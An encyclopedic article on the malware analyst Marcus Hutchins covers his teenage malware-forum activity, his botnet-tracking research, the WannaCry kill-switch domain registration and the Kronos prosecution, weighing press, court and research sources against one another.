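# Marcus Hutchins (MalwareTech): malware research, WannaCry, the Kronos prosecution and public commentary

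## From malware forums to the MalwareTech blog and botnet tracking

Marcus Hutchins, born in 1994, is a British malware analyst who writes as MalwareTech. In May 2017, working from his parents' house in Devon, he registered an internet domain that turned out to stop WannaCry, malware that was locking computers in British hospitals and in about 150 countries. Less than three months later, the FBI arrested him in Las Vegas over malware he had written when he was younger, and in 2019 he pleaded guilty to two charges. He now works as a threat researcher for the security company Expel and comments publicly on security, including on how much AI changes hacking.

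Malware is software designed to harm, spy on or take control of a computer without its owner's consent. Three kinds matter most in Hutchins's career. A banking trojan steals online banking credentials. Ransomware encrypts files and demands payment to restore them. A worm copies itself from computer to computer without having to attach itself to another piece of software (Jeraj, 2020, *The man who stopped WannaCry*). WannaCry was unusual in being both ransomware and a worm.

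A botnet is a group of infected computers, or bots, that one operator controls remotely. The operator usually reaches them through a command-and-control (C2) domain, an internet address that every bot contacts for instructions. If a defender takes control of that address, the bots contact the defender's server instead, which analysts call a sinkhole. Finding the address, or learning the format of the messages that bots exchange, often takes reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled code and behaviour, without the source code. Hutchins came to this work by writing malware.

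### Self-education and the forums

He had little formal training. According to Jeraj, he completed a computer course at school and never went to university. The interviews differ slightly on when he began. He was programming at 12 according to a Bloomberg profile that TechCentral ran in July 2017, but got his first computer at 13 according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations*. He told SecurityWeek that over the next few years he taught himself Visual Basic, PHP, C, C++ and assembly, and that his other schoolwork suffered. Assembly was the most important for his later work, because analysts translate compiled programs into this low-level language to read them.

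Most public information about Hutchins's early forum years comes from his account to *Wired* in 2020. He joined a forum whose members wrote malware largely to impress one another, and at about 14 he contributed a program that extracted saved passwords from Internet Explorer. When that forum closed, he moved to HackForums, a much larger site where members proved themselves by showing that they had a botnet. At 15 he had a botnet of about 8,000 computers, which he had built by tricking BitTorrent users into running fake files. He also sold web hosting to other members and wrote malware to order, including UPAS Kit and Kronos, which later led to his prosecution.

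In interviews he has tended to distinguish writing malicious code from using it. He told SecurityWeek that he wrote hacks rather than doing any hacking, and compared selling the code to selling a kitchen knife without knowing what the buyer would cut. In a 2025 interview on the Darknet Diaries podcast he went further and said that he had never hacked any systems. He was talking about the criminal charges at the time, so perhaps he meant only the malware in the indictment. But the claim is hard to reconcile with his own account of the 8,000-computer botnet, because a botnet of other people's computers is hacking by any ordinary use of the word.

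### What Krebs found

Outside evidence from almost three years before the *Wired* interview supports some of this. Brian Krebs, an American journalist who covers cybercrime, at first doubted that the charges would hold up, then spent more than three weeks tracing the pseudonyms. He published his findings on his site, Krebs on Security (2017), a month after the arrest.

Krebs started with public domain registration records, where a search for Hutchins's name turned up half a dozen domains under a single email address. One of them belonged to Gh0sthosting, a hosting service advertised on HackForums in 2009 and 2010. The same email address led to a Skype account named "Iarkey", and a HackForums user called Iarkey had sold the hosting, telling customers that it was "mainly for blackhats wanting to phish". In another post Iarkey gave his age as 15. When one HackForums user quotes another, the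 quotation keeps the nickname that the quoted person had at the time, even if they later change it. That let Krebs connect two more nicknames to the same user. Under one of them, "Da Loser", the user had offered a stealer for Internet Explorer and MSN Messenger passwords. Under the other he had posted video tutorials on password-stealing malware, and in one video a chat window in the background shows a login containing the name Hutchins.

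The domain registration records alone would not prove much, because anyone can enter a false name. But the forum posts and the video support the same conclusion, and they date from years before anyone had a reason to care who Iarkey was. They corroborate the password stealer, the hosting business and his age at the time, but not the 8,000-computer botnet, a figure that comes from him.

The more serious accounts were harder to link to him. In 2011 and 2012 a HackForums user called "Element Products" sold a scanner that let malware authors test their code against some 37 antivirus programs without alerting the antivirus companies. The user also sold a form grabber, which captures what people type into web forms, and access to computers he claimed to have infected. Forum members said this was Hutchins, but for almost a week Krebs found nothing to support this. Then a former sales partner told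 him that the scanner's developer had used the name Michael Chanata. That name also appeared in the registration of a site whose contact address matched one of Iarkey's domains, and a thread from July 2011 suggested that Da Loser had used it as a nickname. This is a decent circumstantial case, but it depends at every step on a pseudonym belonging to only one person, and people on the forum swapped names constantly.

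The evidence linking the forums to MalwareTech is stronger. In July 2012, a user called "Touch Me Maybe" posted a malware analysis from what he said was his own blog, and by 2017 that blog's address redirected visitors to malwaretech.com. Normally, only a blog's owner can set up such a redirect.

Krebs wrote that he had no information to support the claim that Hutchins had written or sold Kronos, and Hutchins declined to comment. Brendan Johnston, a forum friend who had gone to prison for his role in selling another trojan, told Krebs that Hutchins had a change of heart in late 2012. Nicholas Weaver, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute, thought Hutchins had mostly stopped in 2013. Hutchins later gave a less favorable account of himself. He told Darknet Diaries that at about 19 he learned that a partner had combined his code with banking malware, and that he kept maintaining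 it for perhaps a year because the partner had hinted at reporting him to the FBI.

### The MalwareTech blog

Hutchins was already blogging while he worked on Kronos. SecurityWeek dates the MalwareTech blog to 2013, and the blog's archive is consistent with that. Its second-to-last page goes back to 22 June 2013, with a post about the leaked source code of the banking trojan Carberp, and one page of older posts follows, so the blog was running by mid-2013 at the latest. The write-up that Krebs found shows that it had a forerunner a year earlier. Hutchins was still working on Kronos in 2014. He says that he left the project and then spent about a year "just" blogging, which means that he continued the blog without the other work. SecurityWeek adds that criminals read the blog alongside security professionals and paid him for the demonstration code he published.

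The early MalwareTech posts were mostly explainers. The blog's archive for the last months of 2013 lists beginners' guides to form grabbers and peer-to-peer botnets. If Krebs is right, Hutchins had been selling a form grabber the year before. The studies of live botnets that made him well known appeared from the end of 2015.

MalwareTech's *Kelihos Analysis* (2015) examines a botnet that had survived several takedowns. Hutchins unpacked the small program that first lands on a victim's computer and found a scrambled list of 70 to 80 internet addresses from which it could download the rest. Most of the addresses were home connections. When he sent random text to one of these supposed servers, it dropped the connection, whereas a normal web server would have returned an error. When he queried it for the address of a nonexistent domain, it returned a different valid address each time. The supposed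 servers were infected home computers that the botnet used as its own infrastructure. Hutchins attributed the failed takedowns to the operator's use of exploit kits, which infect visitors to hacked websites and allowed him to build a new network within days of losing one.

Necurs, which he analysed two months later in MalwareTech's *Necurs.P2P* (2016), was better defended. It was a hybrid whose bots took orders from central C2 servers, as in a conventional botnet, but learned the addresses of those servers from one another. If defenders seized the servers, the operators could announce new ones through the bots. Outsiders could not announce false ones, because every announcement needed a signature made with the operators' 2048-bit key. The operators, rather than the bots, also compiled the lists of other bots, about 2,000 addresses at a time, and could remove any address that belonged to a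 security company.

Other analysts relied on this work. That September, Poland's national computer emergency team described the botnet in *Necurs* (Krasuski, 2016), using MalwareTech's figures of a couple of million infected machines, with several hundred thousand online at any moment.

The blog also served as his CV. In MalwareTech's *Infosec Without a Degree* (2016), he wrote that the only job he had ever applied for was at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and that the CV he sent was a set of links to his posts plus a joke about a swimming badge. TechCentral reports that he had an interview there but went to Kryptos Logic, a Los Angeles security company of about 25 people, after it made him a better offer. Its chief executive, Salim Neino, had come across the blog. According to MalwareTech's *The Kelihos Botnet* (2017), it was specifically his Kelihos tracker that Neino had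 seen, and Neino contracted him to build one for the company because none of its own reverse engineers wanted to work on Kelihos.

Sources disagree on when Hutchins was hired. TechCentral gives 2015, while Leovy (2017), in *Pulling the plug on huge hacking*, and Hutchins himself give 2016. The later year is much more likely, because Hutchins wrote in a post on 7 December 2015 that he had never looked at Kelihos before, so the Kelihos tracker that caught Neino's eye could not yet have existed.

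Leovy reports that both Hutchins's skill and his ethics impressed Neino, who told Bloomberg that Hutchins had been solving hard problems "and he wasn't doing it for monetary reward". That was a fair description of the botnet research, which Hutchins had begun unpaid, but not of his whole career up to then.

### How botnet tracking works

Hutchins told Darknet Diaries that his job was to get onto the criminals' network, see all the victims from there and alert them. His method depended on how the botnet was built.

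The simple case is a botnet that relies on C2 domains. Criminals let these domains expire, or write domains into their malware that they have not yet registered. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) describes how an analyst looks for such domains in active botnets, registers them and points them at a sinkhole. The sinkhole records the address of every infected computer that connects, which shows how large the botnet is and where its victims are. Meanwhile, the analyst reverse engineers the malware to look for a flaw that would allow them to use the domain to stop it altogether. Hutchins had registered several thousand such domains in the year before WannaCry, so the registration that made him famous was routine work.

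Peer-to-peer botnets take more effort to track because there may be no domain to register. In Kelihos, only about one bot in ten could accept incoming connections. These roughly 600 bots, which Hutchins calls supernodes, passed messages between the other bots and six hidden servers. He first had to work out the message format, which took hours of stepping through the program because its author had removed the descriptive labels found in earlier versions. He then wrote software that contacted one supernode to get its list of others, and did the same with each supernode listed until no new ones turned up.

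That gave him the supernodes but not the other 90 per cent of the botnet, which only connected outwards. He had to become a supernode to see those bots. Whenever his software exchanged lists with a real supernode, it added the address of one of his own machines. The address spread from list to list, and ordinary bots began to connect to it. He wanted enough fake supernodes for every bot to reach him at least once a day, but not so many that the operator would suspect a takedown. At first he wrote software that fully imitated a real supernode. Then someone in his online chat channel suggested that he could ignore the bots' requests for commands without losing his place in the network. He did so, and avoided relaying criminal commands, which is an offence in some countries. This method would not have worked on Necurs, because its operators wrote the lists.

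A sinkhole can overcount infections because it records internet addresses, and many home connections get a new address every day, so one infected laptop can appear dozens of times. In MalwareTech's *Mapping Mirai* (2016), Hutchins gives the example of Mariposa, whose largest botnet had about 400,000 infections by his figures. The official estimate of 10 to 15 million came from combining several operators' botnets and counting unique addresses for ten months. A sinkhole can also undercount when a whole office shares one address. These errors matter less for notifying victims, since an internet provider can often find the customer from an address and a time.

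### Mirai and Lloyds Bank

Mirai, the subject of that post, infected cameras, routers and other household devices and used them for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a target with traffic until it fails. In September 2016 it had hit Krebs's website and then the French hosting company OVH, in what people were calling the largest such attack on record. It spread by trying 62 factory-set passwords on any device that accepted login attempts. Winward (2017) records in *Mirai* that the malware's author released the source code on 30 September on HackForums, the site where Hutchins had spent his teens.

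Every Mirai bot scanned the internet for new victims, so Hutchins could count the bots without breaking into anything. He and a collaborator set up about 500 decoy servers that imitated vulnerable devices and logged the address of any visitor that sent a command specific to Mirai. In 12 hours they counted 72,000 unique addresses. New ones were still arriving at about 4,000 an hour, which would add 48,000 over another 12 hours, so he estimated 120,000 for a full day.

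The short window was a sensible precaution against the double counting he had complained of, but the extrapolation is less reliable. His own graph shows the hits falling sharply after about 14 hours, and he could only guess why (perhaps each bot scanned each address once). Still, his total was close to OVH's figure, and it was a useful corrective to the claims of 1 to 1.5 million then circulating. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017), based on seven months of tracking, later put Mirai's peak at 600,000 infections. The two numbers need not conflict, since his covers a single day.

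The strength of a DDoS attack depends on how many bots are online at the same moment, which helps explain why a mid-sized botnet like Mirai could attack so hard. People switch their computers off, and in one conventional botnet that Hutchins tracked, between 4 and 20 per cent of the infected machines were online at any given time. Routers and security cameras are usually left on, and the hits from Mirai stayed level through the day until the drop.

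Decoys can count bots but not control them, so tracking alone could not end a Mirai offshoot's attack on Lloyds Bank. According to *Wired*, Hutchins tracked down the person running it, appealed to him directly by drawing on his own past, and persuaded him to stop. The closest outside support for this account is a statement by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) reproduces. It credits the company with significant intelligence on Mirai and on DDoS threats to British organisations, but mentions neither Lloyds nor Hutchins.

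## WannaCry and the domain registration of 12 May 2017

WannaCry infected computers through a flaw in SMB, the protocol Windows uses to share files over a network. By most accounts, the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed EternalBlue, an exploit for this flaw, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole and published it. Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March 2017, two months before the outbreak, but many organisations had not installed it. Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock*, a study by the security company Sophos, reports that more than 97 per cent of detections at the time came from Windows 7, although much of the early blame fell on the outdated Windows XP. When Kryptos Logic tried to infect its own XP machines over a network, some crashed but none became infected.

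An infected computer tried to connect to others on its own network and to random addresses across the internet. If it found a vulnerable one, the exploit put a copy of WannaCry there and ran it, without the user having to click on anything. The new copy encrypted the user's files, demanded $300 in Bitcoin and tried to infect other computers in the same way. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, records no case of WannaCry spreading through the NHS email system, although early coverage, including the Associated Press's *An alert researcher, cooperation helped stem cyberattack* (2017), suggested that the malware got in through email attachments.

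In England the attack affected at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked staff out of devices at 34 of them, and the other 46 reported disruption without an infection, some because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. The attack also hit 595 GP practices. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated more than 19,000 in all, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. In *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) found no significant change in total activity across all trusts that week, but about 6 per cent fewer admissions a day at the infected hospitals.

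### The afternoon of the attack

Hutchins was supposed to have the week off. In his MalwareTech post the next day, he puts the start of the campaign at about 8 am UTC (9 am in Britain), when Cisco's records show the first queries for WannaCry's domain. He got up at ten, saw nothing unusual on the UK's threat-sharing platform and later went out to lunch. When he came home at about 2:30 pm, the platform was full of reports from the NHS. Ransomware at one public body was not unusual, but simultaneous infections across the country were, and he doubted that phishing emails could explain them.

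Hutchins got a sample with the help of a fellow researcher known as Kafeine. When Hutchins ran it in his analysis environment, it tried to contact a long nonsense domain that nobody owned, so he registered the domain. This cost $10.69, according to *'Accidental hero' halts ransomware attack and warns* (Khomami and Solon, 2017). According to *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino* (2017), which his chief executive wrote for a US congressional hearing, the team found the check at about 10 am Eastern time. That is 3 pm in Britain, which fits Hutchins's account. The National Audit Office dates the activation to the evening, but that is probably when people understood what the registration had done, rather than when it took effect.

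Before the new domain had become reachable everywhere, Hutchins ran the sample again. This time it encrypted the dummy files he had left and began trying to connect to random addresses on the port that SMB uses. He suspected it was using the leaked NSA exploit and tweeted what he had seen. Seconds after the domain went live, an analyst from Talos, Cisco's threat research group, asked him for the sample and then could not get it to do anything. This was the first sign that the registration had stopped the malware, but Hutchins had no time to investigate because his sinkhole servers were close to their maximum load.

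At around 6:23 pm Hutchins asked a colleague to check whether the domain would change, since some malware generates new domains by algorithm. TechCrunch identifies the colleague as Jamie Hankins, who went by 2sec4u and also worked for Kryptos Logic from his home in the UK. About five minutes later, the colleague replied that Hutchins's registration of the domain had triggered the encryption. Hutchins contacted Kafeine, who sent him a new tweet by Darien Huss, a research engineer at the American security company Proofpoint. Huss had reached the opposite conclusion, that "execution fails now that domain has been sinkholed".

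TechCrunch's account, which draws on the two colleagues' messages, doesn't mention Huss and says they took about 45 minutes to understand the code. Both versions can be true, but Hutchins's post, written within a day, credits Huss's tweet with the correct reading, which Huss had made public while Hutchins was still checking it.

### The domain check and the two-run test

The code that caused the panic is a single if-else statement, which runs before anything else in the program:

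- If the domain answers, the program exits.
- If the domain does not answer, the program installs itself, encrypts the computer's files and spreads.

Someone who tracks botnets would expect the reverse, because a bot normally contacts a domain to get its commands. Hutchins wrote that Huss's screenshot was inconclusive because it did not show what the surrounding code did with the result.

To test this, Hutchins ran the sample with the domain reachable, and nothing happened. He then edited his machine's hosts file, a local list that overrides normal address lookups, so that the connection would fail. This time the sample encrypted the machine. Only the connection had changed, so a successful connection had to be what stopped the malware. This also explained why the Talos analyst had got no results from a sample that had worked for Hutchins shortly before. Hutchins wrote that he was jumping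 around with excitement at having been "ransomwared", but he said nothing publicly until he had reverse engineered the code to make sure.

### Why the check was there

Most people call the check a kill switch, which describes its effect, but it is less clear whether its authors meant it as one. Khomami and Solon reported in the *Guardian* that the creator had included it as a way to stop the spread, and Huss also told the Associated Press that the authors had left in a kill switch.

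Hutchins thought the domain check was a badly designed test for a sandbox, an isolated system where analysts run malware. Some sandboxes answer every address lookup themselves, even for domains that do not exist, so that the malware behaves as if it were online. Malware can exploit this by looking up an unregistered domain. The lookup fails on a real computer but succeeds in such a sandbox, and the malware can then exit before the analyst learns anything.

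Hutchins knew this sandbox check from Necurs, a botnet he had analysed the year before. Necurs looks up five random domains and exits only if all five return the same address. Registering one of them would not stop Necurs, because the next copy would try different ones. WannaCry used one fixed domain, so once he had registered it, every copy that could reach it got the response that its developers had presumably expected only in a sandbox.

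Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, found neither the kill switch nor the sandbox explanation satisfactory. He argued that researchers register such domains all the time, so any competent author would have known that someone would soon register this one, and that there are better ways to build both a kill switch and a sandbox test. He has a point, but WannaCry's authors may not have been competent, and the sandbox theory at least has a precedent in Necurs. Mackenzie also considers the sandbox theory more likely, while conceding that only the authors could settle the question.

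Grooten was also responding to a wilder theory, which circulated after Hutchins's arrest that August, that Hutchins had planted the check himself to play the hero. This would have been a poor plan, because anyone analysing the sample could have registered the domain before him. Grooten, who knows Hutchins personally, thought he was no more likely than anyone else to be behind WannaCry.

### How accidental it was

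Newspapers called Hutchins an "accidental hero", but Kryptos Logic insisted that "this was no accident". Hutchins routinely registered malware domains, partly in the hope of using them against the malware. He registered this one deliberately, but he thought it was an ordinary command-and-control address and did not know that registering it would stop WannaCry, so "accidental" is a fair description of the effect.

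Hutchins also had some luck. He registered the domain before anyone had worked out what the code did with it. The if-else statement could just as easily have been the other way round, so that registering the domain triggered the malware, which is why the five minutes of panic were reasonable.

Grooten is probably right that somebody else would have registered the domain if Hutchins had not, but the timing mattered. Of the 34 trusts where WannaCry locked devices, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England. NHS England believes this was because the worm reached those regions before the registration. Officials later found another 21 trusts whose systems had tried to contact the domain but had not been locked. Some of these attempts may have come from security staff running checks, but others probably came from infections that the registration had made harmless.

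### Keeping the domain online

The domain had to keep responding, because if the sinkhole failed, every new copy of WannaCry would start encrypting files. Hutchins and Hankins, both in their early twenties, spent the next few days keeping the sinkhole online.

On Saturday morning Mirai, which the two had been tracking publicly, began flooding the domain with junk traffic, and other floods followed. The sinkhole stayed up because its operators could add servers at Amazon as the load grew. Kryptos Logic also thanked the hosting company OVH, which Mirai had targeted the year before, for keeping pace. French police seized two of the servers from a data centre, apparently believing that the domain was spreading WannaCry. Hankins worked about 92 hours in five days, sleeping on his couch with his laptop open. Kryptos Logic called him an "unsung hero" and credited him with building up the infrastructure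 that absorbed the attacks.

Several companies offered to take the domain over. Hutchins was reluctant at first because he thought a handover would make it harder to identify and warn the victims. But he and Hankins were exhausted, and they approached Cloudflare, which protects websites against floods of traffic. The handover finished just after midnight on 16 May. By July 2019, TechCrunch reported, the domain had not gone down once, though Cloudflare was still receiving a few requests a year to take it offline from people who made the same mistake as the police.

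Altered versions of WannaCry appeared with different domains. Suiche (2017), in *WannaCry — New Variants Detected!*, describes receiving one on 14 May, finding its new domain in less than a minute and registering it. He then worked with Hutchins and Hankins to direct its traffic to sinkhole servers, and counted about 10,000 machines in 76 countries that the new domain had stopped from spreading the infection. The next day, the security company Check Point registered another domain, which was receiving about one connection per second. Kryptos Logic suspected that someone with basic skills had edited the original file, since anyone who wanted money or damage could have removed the domain check altogether.

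### How many computers

Two weeks after the outbreak, Kryptos Logic published several estimates that are easy to confuse:

| Kryptos Logic's figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 727,000 | Internet addresses that probably belonged to victims |
| A few hundred thousand | Systems that the ransomware disrupted before the registration |
| 2 to 3 million | Further systems that the worm broke into without disrupting them |
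| 14 to 16 million | Infections and reinfections that the registration made harmless |

Only the first comes fairly directly from the sinkhole's records, after the company had filtered out junk traffic and curious visitors. In MalwareTech's *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (2017), Hutchins explained that his public graph slightly overstated the number of infections, because people had posted links to the domain as the news spread and thousands of others had clicked on them. Excluding web browsers, he had counted 416,989 connections by 19 May.

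The number of disrupted systems is harder to establish, because the sinkhole could not record computers until the domain was registered, and by then the worst damage had happened. Most of the computers it counted were ones it had saved. This casts doubt on the widely circulated figure of 200,000 victims, which Kryptos Logic presumed had come from its own sinkhole. Gary Warner, a computer forensics researcher quoted in Newswise's *Cybercrime expert says computer infection rate of WannaCry attack may not be as widespread as initially reported*, pointed out that the count covered computers that had tried to reach the domain, and that the malware had shut itself down on those that succeeded.

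To estimate the number of systems behind the addresses, Kryptos Logic looked at how often each address contacted the domain. WannaCry checks the domain once when it starts, not every few minutes like an ordinary bot. Yet some addresses connected tens of thousands of times a day. No single computer restarts that often, so the company concluded that many computers were sharing those addresses.

But the number of connections doesn't equal the number of computers either. When the domain answers, the program exits and leaves the computer as vulnerable as before, so another infected computer can break in again an hour later. A computer broken into ten times a day for two weeks would add 140 connections to the total. Kryptos Logic thought that almost 150,000 connections from one organisation in about a week could have come from anywhere between 15,000 and 150,000 machines.

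For this reason, the figure of 14 to 16 million does not count separate computers. Hutchins nevertheless treats it as if it does in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), citing the company's post for the statement that WannaCry spread to approximately 3 to 16 million computers. His lower figure is a fair reading of that post, but the upper one counts reinfections as new machines. He could have cited Neino's testimony in partial support. Neino said that 60 million attempts in the first month could have affected at least 10 to 15 million unique systems, but did not explain the conversion. That December, after about 900 million attempts in total, Kryptos Logic stated that it did not measure unique systems and that separating out the reinfections was not practical.

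### What the registration left undone

Registering the domain did not decrypt files or patch computers. It also did not protect computers that could not reach the domain because they were on an isolated network or because an internet provider had blocked the address by mistake. After outbreaks at Boeing and Honda, Kryptos Logic (2018) warned that restarting a router could set off the encryption if an infected machine was nearby. In March 2018, the company recorded about 100 million connection attempts from 2.7 million addresses.

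Hutchins had warned in his first post that someone could remove the check and try again. Someone did so within two days, but the file that Suiche examined had a damaged archive where the encryption program should have been, so it could spread but not encrypt. That file accounted for 29 per cent of the 5.1 million attempted infections that Sophos logged in the last three months of 2018. Mackenzie's team obtained 2,725 different versions, all of which bypassed the check and had a damaged archive.

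In his 2026 post, Hutchins writes that anyone who puts an empty server online will still see WannaCry infection attempts, because the kill switch stopped the ransomware but not the worm. This explanation is slightly too simple, since in the original program a successful connection to the domain stops both the spreading and the encryption. The remaining attempts must come from edited copies and from machines that cannot reach the domain.

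### The press finds him

Until that weekend few people knew MalwareTech's real name. He had given reporters a few details about himself but had asked to stay anonymous because his work made him enemies among criminals. According to The Outline's *UK tabloids doxxed the hero hacker who stopped a global cyberattack* (2017), the *Mail*, the *Sun*, the *Telegraph* and the *Mirror* identified him in about a day. They published his photograph and tracked down his friends. TechCrunch adds that some of these friends were offered money for information. Other journalists and security researchers condemned the newspapers' conduct.

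Reporters camped outside the house while Hutchins was still dealing with the attacks on the sinkhole. He tweeted that he did not fear for his safety and was only unhappy that the doorbell kept ringing while he tried to clear up Friday's mess. Hankins, whose name was not public either, bought him all the Sunday papers as a keepsake and worked out how to leave his own home by the back if the reporters came there next.

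## The Kronos prosecution, 2017 to 2019

In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Plea Agreement* (2019), Hutchins admitted that between July 2012 and September 2015 he helped create two pieces of malware, UPAS Kit and Kronos, and sold them with a partner. The court papers identify the partner only by aliases such as Vinny and Aurora123. Hutchins wrote and updated the code, Vinny advertised it and dealt with customers, and they agreed to share the profits. Hutchins was about 18 at the start of this period and 21 at the end.

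### UPAS Kit and Kronos

Both programs hid on a victim's computer and sent passwords and financial data to whoever had bought the malware. They had form grabbers, like the one Krebs believed Hutchins had sold on the forums, and web injects, which change a web page before the victim sees it. A web inject can add a request for a PIN to a bank's real login page. Kronos also recorded keystrokes. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Sentencing Memorandum* (2019), an FBI computer scientist who examined both programs considered Kronos an updated UPAS Kit. Hutchins had told an acquaintance in 2015 that Kronos was "really just Upas with some tweaks".

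According to the court papers, Vinny sold UPAS Kit for $1,500 on 3 July 2012 and Kronos for $2,000 on 11 June 2015. Both buyers were FBI informants in the Eastern District of Wisconsin, which is why Hutchins, who was from Devon, was prosecuted in Milwaukee. Other customers were presumably criminals, but there were fewer than Hutchins had hoped. In November 2014 he complained that he had made only $8,000 from five sales, when he had expected about $100,000 a year.

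Hutchins made that complaint to the same acquaintance, a man in California, in online chats that the FBI later recovered. The chats are a useful check on his account that he continued because Vinny had hinted at reporting him to the FBI. In March 2015 he did write that he wanted to be done with selling Kronos but could not find anyone to take over, and in May he expected Vinny to press him for a repair if sales were good. The messages in the plea agreement contain no mention of a threat, although prosecutors chose which ones to include.

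In other messages he sounds less reluctant. He had written a feature for controlling a victim's computer remotely, and he refused to hand it over until he could be sure Vinny was not cheating him on sales. When the acquaintance suggested selling Kronos without Vinny, Hutchins declined because it was "too risky". Vinny may well have threatened him at some point, but by late 2014 Hutchins knew what Kronos was for and wanted it to sell.

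The plea also contradicts his later statement that he had never hacked any systems. He accepted as true the facts in the first two counts of the U.S. Department of Justice's *First Superseding Indictment* (2018), including that in December 2014 he broke into the control panels of Phase Bot, malware he saw as a competitor to Kronos, and then published the flaw on the MalwareTech blog. He told the acquaintance that he had "just hacked all his customers", meaning those of Phase Bot's author. The post was security research, as readers would have assumed, but it also hurt a rival.

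### The arrest and the reaction

The FBI began investigating UPAS Kit in 2012 and Kronos in 2015. By late 2016 it had the chat logs, so Hutchins was a suspect about six months before WannaCry. On 11 July 2017 a grand jury, a group of citizens who decide whether serious charges can go ahead, approved the six counts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2017). The counts covered only Kronos and only the year from July 2014.

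Judge J.P. Stadtmueller's ruling in *United States v. Hutchins* (2019) describes the arrest and interview. Hutchins had spent a week in Las Vegas for the hacker conference Def Con. On 2 August, FBI agents followed him through the airport and arrested him in a lounge, earlier than planned, so that he could not drink before the interview, which lasted about 105 minutes. He said some of his code had ended up in malware, but he denied developing Kronos and said he had stopped writing code for malware before he was 18. The agents did not show him the arrest warrant until almost 80 minutes into the recording, when they told him it had "nothing to do with WannaCry".

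*Why the FBI Arrested the Hero Who Stopped the WannaCry Attacks* (Roberts, 2017) reports that some hackers at first feared the FBI had arrested Hutchins over his WannaCry research. Once the charges were public, many people in security assumed that the FBI had made a mistake. Techdirt's *The Indictment Against Malware Researcher Marcus Hutchines Is Really Weird* (2017) quotes Kevin Beaumont, a friend and colleague, who wrote that fighting this kind of malware was all Hutchins did and that he passed his findings to US law enforcement. Others pointed to an old tweet in which Hutchins had asked whether anyone had a sample of Kronos. Techdirt was sympathetic to him but noted that the real author could have posted the same thing to avert suspicion. That caution was sensible, since Hutchins later admitted that he had worked hard to conceal his role.

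His supporters also gave money. StationLM's *Darknet Diaries*, a summary of his interview on that podcast, credits the security researcher Tara Wheeler with organising the collection for his bail, which it puts at $30,000 in cash. Hundreds of people also donated to his legal defence fund, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2019). Krebs's investigation made it harder to believe that this was a case of mistaken identity, but it did not settle whether the charges were legally sound.

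Hutchins pleaded not guilty on 14 August (Berengaut, 2017). He had spent only a few days in jail, but the terms of his release kept him in the United States until the case ended. *No prison for British cyber expert in malware case* (Moreno, 2019) reports that he worked as a security consultant in California during that time.

### Motions, new charges and the plea

On 30 March 2018 the defence filed five motions, which emptywheel's *After Reiterating Orin Kerr's Arguments* (2018) summarises. Hutchins's lawyers wanted the court to exclude the airport interview and dismiss the charges on several grounds. They also wanted prosecutors to identify the ten or more computers he had allegedly conspired to damage. In their response, prosecutors admitted one drafting error and said they would correct it with a new indictment.

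The new indictment, of 5 June 2018, did much more than that. It brought in UPAS Kit, moved the start of the conspiracy back to July 2012 and raised the number of counts from six to ten. The four additions were:

- a second count for advertising Kronos
- helping someone to access computers without authorisation
- lying to the FBI
- conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which means fraud by electronic communication

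The charge of lying was based on the airport interview. Prosecutors alleged that Hutchins had told the agents he did not know his code was part of Kronos until he reverse engineered the malware in 2016. In the chats, he had discussed his role in developing it as early as November 2014.

Some who sided with the defence believed that the government was punishing Hutchins for not becoming an informant. Marcy Wheeler, an independent journalist who covered the case critically, stated this most clearly in emptywheel's *MalwareTech's Judge Seems More Sympathetic to Hutchins* (2019). She wrote that he was "unable or unwilling" to inform and had come to the FBI's attention only because he stopped WannaCry. The claim about WannaCry is wrong if the FBI had his chat logs in 2016, as prosecutors told the court. The claim about informing is harder to assess. Hutchins did tell the agents that he had been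 out of criminal hacking too long to have useful contacts, and correcting a drafting error does not require four more charges. But prosecutors often add charges when a defendant fights a case, and this evidence does not show that they added these because he would not inform.

The defence filed new motions against the longer indictment. Magistrate Judge Nancy Joseph recommended in October 2018 that the court reject all of them, and Stadtmueller did so in February 2019. He criticised the agents for their "abject failure" to follow the rule on telling a suspect about the warrant and the charge. He also accepted that a British suspect might misunderstand the American warning. Police in Britain tell people that staying silent may harm their defence, so Hutchins could have thought that talking would help him. But Stadtmueller allowed prosecutors to use the interview because the agents had read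 Hutchins his rights and asked about Kronos early on, and Hutchins kept answering after he had seen the warrant.

Two months later Hutchins agreed to plead guilty to two counts, and in return prosecutors agreed to drop the other eight. Prosecutors filed the plea agreement on 19 April 2019, and he entered the plea in court on 2 May. The text of the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Marcus Hutchins Pleads Guilty to Creating and Distributing the Kronos Banking Trojan* (2019) correctly gives the two counts as conspiracy to commit computer fraud and advertising a device used to intercept electronic communications, although its title is imprecise. Neither offence covers simply writing malware. News reports often get the counts wrong. Moreno, for example, describes them as creating the malware and conspiring to distribute it.

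### Software as an interception device

The advertising count depends on the Wiretap Act, an American law against secretly intercepting communications. It prohibits selling or advertising any "electronic, mechanical, or other device" that is mainly useful for this purpose. The law professor Orin Kerr, a former federal prosecutor, questioned almost immediately whether a program can be a device. Techdirt quotes his analysis, which cites *Potter v. Havlice*, a 2008 Ohio case about software for spying on a child or spouse. The court concluded that the software was not a device because it could not intercept anything until someone installed it on a computer.

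Prosecutors cited other cases in which courts had treated spyware as a device. Hutchins's lawyers replied that the software in those cases was already running on a computer, so the courts had no reason to consider the software and the computer separately. Vinny had advertised and sold only code.

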